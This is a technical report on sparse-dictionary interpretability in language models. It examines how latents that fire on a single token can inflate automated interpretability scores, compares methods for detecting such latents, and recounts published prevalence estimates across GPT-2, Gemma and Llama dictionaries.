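# How token-identity latents affect automated interpretability scores for sparse dictionaries

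## Sparse dictionaries and how their latents are scored

A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying a language model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. The dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the dictionary, called a latent (or "feature" in many papers). Researchers hope that a latent stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence, two examples from *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023).

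Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of latents, too many to explain by hand. So researchers have one language model, the explainer, write a description of each latent, and another, the scorer, use that description to predict where the latent is active in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how well the scorer predicts this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the main tool for judging how interpretable a dictionary is. Researchers also use it to compare dictionary designs.

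Token-identity latents make the test easy. Such a latent is active on one word, such as "papers", wherever it occurs, and on nothing else. A description of two or three words covers it, and the scorer only has to look for the word. Dictionaries contain these latents because of how language models represent text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may take several. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer consists of attention and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" a few words earlier. The MLP processes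 each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Written out for the token at position $t$, after $L$ layers, it is

$$x_t^{(L)} = e_t + \sum_{l<L}\left(\text{attention output}_t^{(l)} + \text{MLP output}_t^{(l)}\right),$$

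where $e_t$ is the embedding. Before the first attention step the stream holds nothing about the neighbouring words. Further up it holds a good deal about them, but the embedding is still one of the terms in the sum. Information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out (they also saw hints that some components do remove it). A dictionary that learns from the residual stream therefore has some signal about the current token to work with at almost any depth.

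### From activations to latents

A model's individual neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of many neurons. These directions can overlap with little interference if only a few features are present at once. If this is right, a dictionary meant to recover the features needs more directions than the activation vector has entries.

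The usual way to learn one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, into $M$ latent activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves no value negative and sets most of them to exactly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the input from the latents that remain:

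$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the latent is active. If only latents 17 and 402 are active, at 3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is the bias plus $3d_{17} + 1.5d_{402}$. In its basic form, training minimises

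$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity usually means a worse reconstruction, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*. Neither term measures meaning or what the language model does with the vector afterwards.

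A dictionary's width, $M$, is its number of latents, and its L0 is the mean number of latents active per token. For the benchmark suite *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a much wider one, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4. Some papers give the width as an expansion factor, $M/n$. For example, the residual stream in Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so an expansion factor of 32 gives 73,728 latents.

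A dictionary can have a good trade-off between L0 and reconstruction and still be uninformative. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent at a time. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each, but nobody would learn anything from it. This is one reason to score the latents themselves.

Designs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

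- ReLU dictionaries, the original kind, set negative values to zero and rely on the penalty in the loss above, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that survive.
- TopK dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.
- BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, so that one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at $k$; it comes from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*.
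- JumpReLU, the design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka dictionaries are nested: the first few latents must reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full width.
- Transcoders take in the input of an MLP and predict its output, where an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it started from.

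A transcoder is not, strictly speaking, an autoencoder, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) judges its latents by the same methods. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the cross-layer version as predicting contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

### A latent for a word and a latent for a phrase

The "papers" latent is active in "the group published two papers", "she left her divorce papers on the table" and "papers, please". The words around the token make little or no difference. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-token feature as one that responds to a single vocabulary item and its morphological variants. Dunefsky and colleagues use "context-free" for much the same thing. Turning these descriptions into a rule a computer can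 apply takes care, and different rules pick out different latents.

A contextual latent depends on more than the current token. Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier work on explaining individual units: one that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but not on "stop" in general. The last token is the same in "don't stop" and "the bus stop", so the unit must depend on the word before it. The description "the word 'stop'" covers every passage in which the unit is active, but also many in which it is inactive. It still received a high interpretability score because the scoring method gave much more weight to hits than to false positives.

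Frequency is one reason to expect a dictionary to devote latents to single words. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) argues that common tokens and short phrases dominate the training data, and that the current token and its near neighbours already approximate much of the activation vector. A latent for a common token therefore reduces reconstruction error often and by a useful amount.

The other is the pressure for sparsity. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words in general, such as "she", "her", "girl" and names including "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. Representing the name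 with separate "female" and "Lily" latents requires both to be active. If the "Lily" direction already includes the female part, one latent is enough and the loss is lower, but the general latent no longer covers every female word. Researchers call this feature absorption, and the nested training of Matryoshka dictionaries is meant to prevent it.

None of this makes a "papers" latent a mistake, and its description can be exactly right. Cho and colleagues chose to study such latents because the vocabulary supplies a ground truth to check them against. The problem arises when an average includes these latents' scores.

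### The scoring pipeline

Most scores come from versions of the same procedure. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that several later groups have followed.

They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave the explainer (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. In one example, the passages include "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer produced a description of prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. They estimated that describing a million latents this way costs about $200.

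Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be concise but miss the weaker cases, while those based on samples from every level of activation can be too vague to be useful. Passage length also matters. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on latents that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. That limit can hurt a contextual latent but not a latent for "papers", whose whole pattern fits into one token.

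Next, the scorer gets the description and a set of new passages, only some of which activate the latent. In detection, it predicts which passages those are. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Simulation is the oldest of these tests and takes the most compute. The scorer predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

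The last step is to average over a sample of latents. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents per dictionary, excluding dead ones that never activate, and test each description on 14 passages: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activation, and two more sampled with a preference for strong activation. The score is the share of correct answers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) averages over 100 latents per dictionary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a similar test to 100 neurons of a model built to be sparse, using ten passages that activate each neuron and ten that do not.

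A score of 0.80 on the even split means something different from 0.80 on *SAEBench* because the two tests have different baselines. A scorer that always answered "not active" would get 50 percent on the even split. On the 14 passages of *SAEBench*, it would get about 71 percent if the latent were inactive on all the random passages. The choice of latents to sample can also affect how scores compare.

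### Two questions about the average

One question is arithmetical: do easy latents raise the average? Let $p$ be the prevalence of token-identity latents, meaning their share of the dictionary, and let $s_T$ and $s_C$ be the mean scores of the token-identity latents and of all the others. The average over the whole dictionary is

$$S = p\,s_T + (1-p)\,s_C = s_C + p\,(s_T - s_C).$$

The last term is the amount that token-identity latents add to the average score. It is large only if they are common and also score well above the rest. Suppose they score 0.95 and the others 0.75. A dictionary in which they make up 30 percent of latents averages 0.81, and one in which they make up 10 percent averages 0.77. Someone comparing the two by average score would prefer the first, although its other latents are no easier to explain. But the gap between $s_T$ and $s_C$ has to be measured, and it could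 be small, because an explainer may look at forty passages containing "papers" and decide that the latent is about academic publishing, which would lower the latent's score.

The other question is whether a high score shows that the dictionary found something the model learned to compute. Bricken and colleagues recognized early that a sparse autoencoder trains only on activations, so its latents could in principle reflect structure in the text without playing any part in how the network works. They therefore looked for effects on the model's output. Token identity is an especially clear example, because activations can carry it even if the model has learned nothing. An embedding table full of random numbers still gives a token the same vector at every occurrence. Heap and colleagues therefore ask whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights.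 In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test the dictionary itself in a related way, by fixing parts of it at random values and training only the rest.

Whether token-identity latents raise a dictionary's average interpretability score is a separate question from whether the model uses what the latents represent. Token-identity latents might raise the average by several points even if the model relies on every one of them to predict the next word. A dictionary with hardly any could still get its score from latents that track patterns in the text the model doesn't use.

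## Deciding which latents count as token-identity latents

The measured prevalence of token-identity latents depends on the rule used to identify them. Under one published rule, the count in the same dictionaries ranges from 148 to 7,171, depending on the rule's settings.

Several common tests check that a latent is active on one word, but not that the word nearly always activates it. A latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" can therefore pass them as easily as the latent for "papers".

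### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. They take the passages that activate the latent most, which are also the ones the explainer sees, and add up the activation on each token. If $a_t$ is the total for token $t$, then

$$q_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_u a_u}, \qquad H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t .$$

If all the activation is on one token, $H$ is 0 bits. A split of 92 percent and 8 percent between two tokens gives about 0.40 bits, and an even spread over eight tokens gives 3 bits. The test takes almost no extra work because the scoring pipeline has already collected the passages.

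Token entropy misses some token-identity latents and wrongly includes other latents. Heap and colleagues count tokens by their vocabulary number, so "papers" and "Papers" are different items, and a latent that is equally active on both has an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0. Merging such variants before computing the entropy fixes this error.

Contextual latents with low entropy are harder to classify. Heap and colleagues show the three passages that most strongly activate a latent in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9b. In all three, the latent is active on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development". Its entropy would be low whether it is active on every "Development" or only in that phrase.

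The entropies that Heap and colleagues print beside individual latents are probably not in bits. Their control latents are active on many unrelated tokens, yet have entropies of only about 0.56 to 0.61, and an even split between just two tokens would give 1 bit. The values look rescaled, so a cut-off taken from them would be wrong for entropies measured in bits.

### Gap ratio, purity and the complete-word rule

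Cho and colleagues start from a saved list of each latent's top 20 activating tokens and set three conditions. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the two largest activations in the list, the first two conditions use

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\text{slots that the most frequent token fills}}{20}.$$

A gap of at least 0.3 means that the second activation is no more than 70 percent of the first. A purity of at least 0.6 means that one token fills at least 12 of the 20 slots. The count ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and the code also merges inflected forms with the same stem. The third condition, the complete-word rule, is meant to exclude word fragments. It requires the token to begin with a word-boundary marker, which in GPT-2 is a space.

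They tried several settings on dictionaries for all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Latents found | Explanation contains the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 81% |

Only the complete-word rule changes between the second and third rows, and it removes 3,863 latents, or 91 percent. Raising the numerical cut-offs has a smaller effect, removing 41 percent of the latents between the first two rows and 59 percent between the last two. The count of 364 latents that Cho and colleagues use as their main result therefore depends mostly on the decision to leave out fragments.

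The latents that the rule removes don't look more contextual than the ones it keeps. The share whose explanation contains the top token rises only from 61 to 64 percent, which implies that about 61 percent of the removed latents also have such an explanation. This is a reason to count them if the goal is to know how many latents are easy to explain.

Cho and colleagues report the 364 latents as 1.48 percent, but they divide a count from all twelve layers by the width of one layer, 24,576. The 364 latents are 0.12 percent of all 294,912 latents.

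The last column of the table shows one of their checks on the method, which uses explanations from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and descriptions of their latents. At the main setting, 64 percent of the selected latents have an explanation that contains the top token, against 8 percent of the rest. This is good evidence that the rule picks up a real difference between latents. A missing match is weaker evidence that a latent is not a token-identity latent, because explainers sometimes describe a topic instead of a word. For example, in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that Cho and colleagues tie to the token "operatorname" has the explanation "mathematical operators and functions".

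The gap ratio may exclude some of the clearest cases. Cho and colleagues do not state whether they merge repeated occurrences of a word before they compare the top two activations. The purity formula counts how many slots the same token fills, which suggests that a word can appear in the list many times. If the gap uses the same list, it can compare two occurrences of one word. Heap and colleagues give the three highest activations of a latent for "papers" in an untrained Pythia-6.9b as 5.72, 5.69 and 5.66. The gap would be

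$$\frac{5.7188 - 5.6875}{5.7188} \approx 0.005,$$

and an obvious token-identity latent would fail.

Other details in the appendix suggest a list of distinct tokens. The appendix describes activations as spread "across the vocabulary", and its entry for "triangle" lists "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". But purity would then be a problem, because a latent that is active on a single spelling would fill only one of the 20 slots and have a purity of 0.05. The safe method is to find the highest activation for each word, take the gap between the top two words, and compute purity from separate occurrences.

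Cho and colleagues call their main setting conservative, and cite a random model of 20 activations in which the 99th percentile of the gap is 0.77. But their cut-off of 0.3 is well inside the range that chance produces, which suggests the setting is lenient. The number of latents also depends on the length of the token list. With a fresh export of the data, the same cut-offs gave 219 latents from the top five tokens and 164 from the top ten. The 364 came from an older export with 20 tokens, so the effect of the longer list can't be separated from that of the different data.

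### Comparing decoder directions with token embeddings

Another test needs no text at all. It uses the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and a token's embedding $e_t$:

$$\cos(d_i, e_t) = \frac{d_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

Cho and colleagues compute this score for every latent-token pair, which takes one matrix multiplication per layer. They select a latent if its highest score exceeds 0.2 and the gap between its two highest scores is in the top 1 percent for that layer. They also exclude whitespace and special tokens. They needed this test because the activation-based one found almost no token-identity latents in LlamaScope, a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to a conversion from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the activations.

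The test can't measure how common token-identity latents are, because it can never select more than about 1 percent of a layer's latents. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 328 of 32,768 latents, which is exactly that limit. It would have selected the same number if half the latents in the dictionary were for single tokens.

A decoder direction also shows what a latent adds to the reconstruction, not when the latent is active. Cho and colleagues checked activity by running 4,096 sequences of text through the model. They found that all 2,872 latents selected in LlamaScope were active on their token at least once, which is only weak evidence that a latent tracks its token.

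Decoder directions also match embeddings less closely in deeper layers, which causes further errors, because the model transforms a token's representation from layer to layer. Dooms and Wilhelm instead compare a latent's weights with the activation that the token produces at the same layer when it appears alone. Even with this method, a high cut-off would miss many latents. In GPT-2, related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.8, and most single-word latents cover both, so these latents average only about 0.4 similarity to a token. Close variants also shrink the gap between the two best matches, so the percentile rule may reject a latent because its word also has a capitalised form.

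### Removing the context

A more direct approach is to remove the context and check whether the latent still activates. Dooms and Wilhelm feed the model each vocabulary item separately, preceded only by the start-of-sequence marker, and count how many tokens strongly activate each latent. The marker matters because the first position in a sequence often has unusual activations that carry little information about the token there. This requires one two-token input per vocabulary item, about 100,000 tokens in total for GPT-2, far fewer than the 10 million that a scoring pipeline may process.

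They count an activation as strong if it exceeds 5. Using a threshold is sensible, since they find that weak activations go with a poor match between the input and the latent's encoder weights. But 5 is not a suitable threshold for other dictionaries. Heap and colleagues show one latent, active on "Pul", with a maximum activation of 3.4, and another, active on "tasks", with a maximum of 130. A cut-off of 5 would miss the first and count very weak activations of the second as strong. A threshold set as a fraction of each latent's maximum works better.

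The test also selects too many latents. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, 76 percent of latents activated on at least one token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm then used these results to predict which tokens would activate each latent in ordinary text. The token that most strongly activated a latent on its own was a match for 39 percent of those latents, and at least one token was a match for 66 percent. For the remaining third, activation on single tokens poorly predicted activation in context.

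Their other test works backwards from a passage. Take the passage that activates the latent most and cut it off at the point of highest activation. Feed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, and record the smallest number of tokens $n$ that brings the activation

- above zero, and
- to at least 90 percent of its maximum.

For "papers", both numbers should be 1. For "don't stop", the second should be at least 2, or more if the tokenizer splits "don't". The 90 percent criterion is more useful because a single token can slightly activate a latent that needs a whole phrase to reach full strength. Dooms and Wilhelm apply the test only to latents whose maximum activation exceeds 10, to ensure that each one detects something.

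The test takes a few short runs of the model per latent, but it relies on one passage. For example, a latent might be active on "bank" except after "river". The word alone activates it fully, so $n$ is 1, even though the latent depends on context. Finding such cases requires same-token negatives, which are passages that contain the latent's usual token but do not activate it.

### Using every activation

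Entropy, gap and purity all come from a latent's strongest activations. If a latent is active 10,000 times in a sample of text, the 20 strongest examples cover 0.2 percent of its activations. All 20 may contain "papers" even if the latent is weakly active on thousands of other words about research.

A token baseline avoids this. For each latent, it records the average activation on each token over all occurrences, including those where the latent is inactive. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, build such a table to rank the tokens that drive a latent. The same table gives the share of a latent's variance that token identity accounts for:

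$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \left(f_i(x_j) - \bar f_{i,t_j}\right)^2}{\sum_j \left(f_i(x_j) - \bar f_i\right)^2}.$$

Here $f_i(x_j)$ is the latent's activation at position $j$, $\bar f_{i,t_j}$ is its average over all occurrences of the token at that position, and $\bar f_i$ is its average over all the text. The measure is older than research on sparse autoencoders in language models. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports it for neurons in translation models, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a similar reduction in variance to find neurons that respond to single words or word fragments.

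Unlike entropy, $R^2$ distinguishes the "papers" latent from the "don't stop" latent. A latent that is equally active on every "papers" and on nothing else has an $R^2$ of 1. A latent that is active only on "stop", at the same strength on one occurrence in ten, has an $R^2$ of about 0.1, although its entropy is also zero.

The average activation for each token should come from one part of the text and the evaluation from another, because a token that occurs only once has an average equal to its one value, which makes the fit look perfect. The calculation should also be repeated with activations recorded only as on or off. A latent may be active on every "papers" but at very different strengths, which lowers $R^2$, and the repeated calculation shows whether this explains a low $R^2$.

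The choice of text also affects the result. Ma and colleagues studied latents that were much more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text. They called a latent highly token-dependent if its top 30 tokens carried more than half of its activation. In the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, 30 of 100 latents met this criterion on mathematics problems and 73 of 100 did on general questions. However, they chose a separate set of 100 latents for each dataset, so the text is not the only difference.

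They also tested causation by inserting a latent's top tokens into unrelated passages and measuring how much its activation changed, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If the change is statistically significant, a latent counts as token-driven when $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5, and weakly token-driven from 0.2. "Token-driven" is a looser category than token identity because some insertions were phrases of two or three tokens, or tokens with the words that usually precede them, and each latent's label came from the insertion with the largest effect. For example, a latent for the phrase "let us consider" could qualify as token-driven.

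### Variants, fragments and small groups

Most of these tests require deciding which tokens count as the same. GPT-2 has separate vocabulary items for a word with and without a leading space, and often for its capitalised form. Merging these variants is reasonable for most purposes, but merging every word with a shared stem is riskier. One latent that Cho and colleagues count as single-token has "parks", "Park", "parking" and "Recreation" among its top activations. "Parking" has little to do with parks, and "Recreation" suggests that the latent responds to a topic.

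Merging can also hide a real dependence on context. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* separates cases in which a string is a whole word, the start of a word or the middle of one, and finds near-duplicate neurons that respond differently to these cases. The best approach is to keep the original token IDs and report results with and without merging.

Word fragments should count as tokens when the purpose is to judge a score. In the trained Pythia model, Heap and colleagues show a latent for "Kre", as in "Kreikas", with almost zero entropy and a fuzzing score of 0.961. Excluding it from the token-identity group because "Kre" is not a word would leave an easy latent among the supposedly contextual ones. Latents for two-token words should be reported separately. If such a latent is active on the second token only after the first, it strictly depends on context, even though a description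 of one word covers it.

Small groups are harder to classify. Dooms and Wilhelm looked through the first 21 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary and found several that respond to a set of tokens. One is active on "weeks", "months" and "years", another on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf". The first set has an obvious meaning and the second doesn't, but in both cases the current token may be enough to predict the activation. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) handles groups by counting how many different tokens cover all of a neuron's activations, and finds that in the largest models a substantial share of neurons in the lower layers need only one to five. Combining such a count with $R^2$ gives four types:

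| Variance that the token explains | Tokens involved | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | "papers" | Token identity, single |
| High | Several | "weeks", "months", "years" | Token identity, group |
| Low | One | "stop" after "don't" | Contextual |
| Low | Many | Film plots | Contextual |

A language model can also classify the latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a judge model only ten strong activations of a latent and has it choose among no clear rule, a surface rule that explains at least eight examples, and a concept that best explains at least six. The surface rules include fixed phrases, names and local syntax, so the category is much wider than token identity.

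### A recommended order of checks

Someone preparing a score can limit the work by running these checks only on the latents that enter the average, often 100 or 1,000.

1. Remove dead latents, merge case and spacing variants, and keep the original vocabulary numbers. Do not exclude fragments.
2. Compute token entropy from the passages that the pipeline has already saved. Use it to sort the latents for inspection, with no final decision yet.
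3. Build the token baseline from a large sample of ordinary text and compute $R^2$ on separate text. This should be the main criterion. Any cut-off is a choice, so give the count at several, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
4. For every latent with low entropy, find the share of its token's occurrences on which it is active. A low share identifies latents like the one for "don't stop", and the inactive occurrences supply same-token negatives for later tests.
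5. For borderline cases, feed the token alone and find the shortest ending that restores 90 percent of the maximum. Use several passages per latent.
6. Read a few dozen latents from each side of the cut-off, with weak activations included, and record how many look misplaced.
7. Use the cosine with token embeddings only as supporting evidence, or when no activations are available.

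## How common they are across layers, widths and architectures

Published estimates of how common token-identity latents are range from about one percent or less, which would hardly affect an average score, to almost half of a dictionary. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided by, and the widest gap is between two counts of the same dictionaries.

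### Two counts of the same GPT-2 dictionaries

Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, known as RES-JB, have 24,576 latents per layer. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. They also tested the latents on tokens presented alone. At layer 8, 76 percent of latents activated on at least one token in this test. Among those, the test's predictions for ordinary text matched for 39 or 66 percent, depending on the criterion. That is 30 or 50 percent of the whole dictionary, on either side of the single-token estimate.

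Their hand labels are consistent with this. They labelled nine of the first 21 latents at layer 8 (43 percent) as single tokens, including "Pier", "told" and "recipe", and four more as collections of tokens. A sample this small is compatible with a single-token share of anywhere from about 24 to 63 percent.

The 364 latents that Cho and colleagues found across the twelve layers of RES-JB make up 0.12 percent of the total. Only one of them is in layer 8, so their rule must have excluded at least eight of the nine latents that Dooms and Wilhelm labelled as single tokens there. Excluding word fragments can't explain this, because the nine include whole words such as "told" and "recipe". Even Cho and colleagues' loosest setting, which allows fragments, gives 12,847 latents, or 4.4 percent.

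Layer 0 provides a check on the strict count, because Bloom's dictionaries take in the residual stream as it enters each layer. Attention has not yet run at layer 0, so no latent there can depend on the surrounding words, but the rule selects only 331 latents, or 1.35 percent. Some of the rejections are correct. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 items, about twice the number of latents, so many latents have to cover several tokens. Still, the rejected latents depend on the surrounding words no more than the accepted ones do.

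The 30 to 50 percent range is therefore a better guide than 0.12 percent for judging a score at layer 8 of GPT-2, though a latent that responds to a single token can still depend on context.

### Recounting Gemma and Llama

Cho and colleagues report that prevalence falls as models grow, from 1.48 percent in GPT-2 Small to 0.47 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B. For layer 0 alone, they give 1.35, 0.50 and 0.01 percent.

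The two figures for Gemma-2-2B are inconsistent. Cho and colleagues divide by the width of one layer, 16,384, so 0.47 percent is 77 latents across all 26 layers. But 0.50 percent at layer 0 is 82 latents in that layer alone. Their appendix suggests that the two figures were measured differently. The layer-by-layer counts for Gemma come from comparing decoder directions with token embeddings, while those for GPT-2 come from activations. The overall figure of 0.47 percent probably comes from activations too.

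The decline at layer 0 also seems to mix the two tests. For Gemma-2-9B, the decoder test finds 76 latents at layer 0, which is 0.46 percent instead of 0.01. Applying the decoder test throughout, and dividing by all the latents in all the layers, gives a different picture:

| Model and dictionaries | Latents found | Share of all latents | Share at layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 3,206 | 0.75% | 0.54% |
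| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 2,265 | 0.28% | 0.72% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 2,626 | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% | 0.79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 3,759 | 0.55% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 2,872 | 0.27% | 0.85% |

The GemmaScope share falls from 0.62 to 0.55 percent between the two Gemma-2 models, much less than a factor of three. The test caps the share at about 1 percent per layer, so the absolute levels mean little.

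"Layer 0" also refers to different places in different models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained their residual-stream dictionaries on the output of each layer, after its attention and MLP. A layer 0 latent in Gemma can therefore depend on earlier words, while one in GPT-2 cannot. This may be one reason why 91 percent of the latents that Cho and colleagues count in GPT-2 are in layer 0, compared with 3 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

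### The 46-fold gap

Cho and colleagues also report that prevalence is 46 times higher in GemmaScope's dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B than in LlamaScope's for Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier abstract of the work, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, gives the same ratio, but only for layer 0.

The ratio of Gemma-2-9B's share to Llama's may rest on very few latents. The published 0.14 percent for Gemma-2-9B matches 23 latents out of 16,384, and one latent out of Llama's 32,768 would make the ratio exactly 46. If those are the counts, a second Llama latent would have cut the ratio to 23. With the decoder test, the overall gap is only twofold, and Llama has the higher share at layer 0.

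The two sets of dictionaries also differ in much more than architecture. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the TopK dictionaries in *Llama Scope* on SlimPajama, a public text collection, with about 50 active latents per token. Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries half as wide, on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' training data. The language models and their tokenizers differ too. Cho and colleagues acknowledge these confounds and base their causal conclusions on comparisons within one model.

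They attribute the near-zero count for LlamaScope to its conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, but this may not be the whole explanation. He and colleagues say the conversion sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The activation-based test uses each latent's strongest activations, most of which should remain unchanged.

### Comparing architectures on one model

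A fairer comparison holds the model and layer fixed. Cho and colleagues applied the decoder test to eight dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,384 latents. Six of them, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, have a prevalence of 0.92 to 0.99 percent. Prevalence is lower in the other two, at 0.38 percent for a Gated dictionary, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and 0.42 percent for P-Anneal, which changes its sparsity penalty during training.

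The six counts are between 150 and 162, close to the test's ceiling of about 164 latents at this width, so their agreement is almost no evidence about architecture. The two low counts are more informative but have at least two possible explanations. These dictionaries may have fewer token-identity latents, or their decoder directions may match the embeddings less closely.

Even the small differences among the six may be noise. The GemmaScope dictionary has 158 token-identity latents in this comparison but 129 in the layer-by-layer count for the same layer and width, a larger gap than the whole spread among the six. Lieberum and colleagues released several dictionaries per layer with different levels of sparsity, which could account for the discrepancy.

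In Gemma-3-1B, the share of token-identity latents is 2.7 times higher in GemmaScope than in the separately trained BatchTopK dictionaries, but in Gemma-2-2B the two shares are nearly equal (see the table above). The BatchTopK dictionaries are twice as wide, so architecture is not the only difference here either.

Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents per dictionary by hand at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. Scores ranged from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics. The mean was 1.7 for a TopK dictionary and 1.1 for a ReLU dictionary, so at most two or three of the latter's 20 latents scored above 1. But Bloom's dictionary, which also uses ReLU, averaged 2.5. The differences are uncertain with samples this small, but they give no reason to think the activation function matters more than other training choices.

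Work on Llama-3.1-8B gives some indirect support for this. He et al. had GPT-4o rate 128 latents from each of six dictionaries on how clear a pattern each latent showed, and found no significant difference between TopK and ReLU dictionaries. The two designs also learned similar decoder directions. Neither result distinguishes token-identity latents from contextual ones.

### Prevalence by depth

Later layers should have fewer token-identity latents, because attention has had more chances to mix in information from other tokens. Heap and colleagues find that the average token entropy of latents rises with depth in trained Pythia models. Dooms and Wilhelm similarly report that single tokens are the most common triggers in early layers and pairs in later ones. Many of these pairs are probably long words that the tokenizer splits in two.

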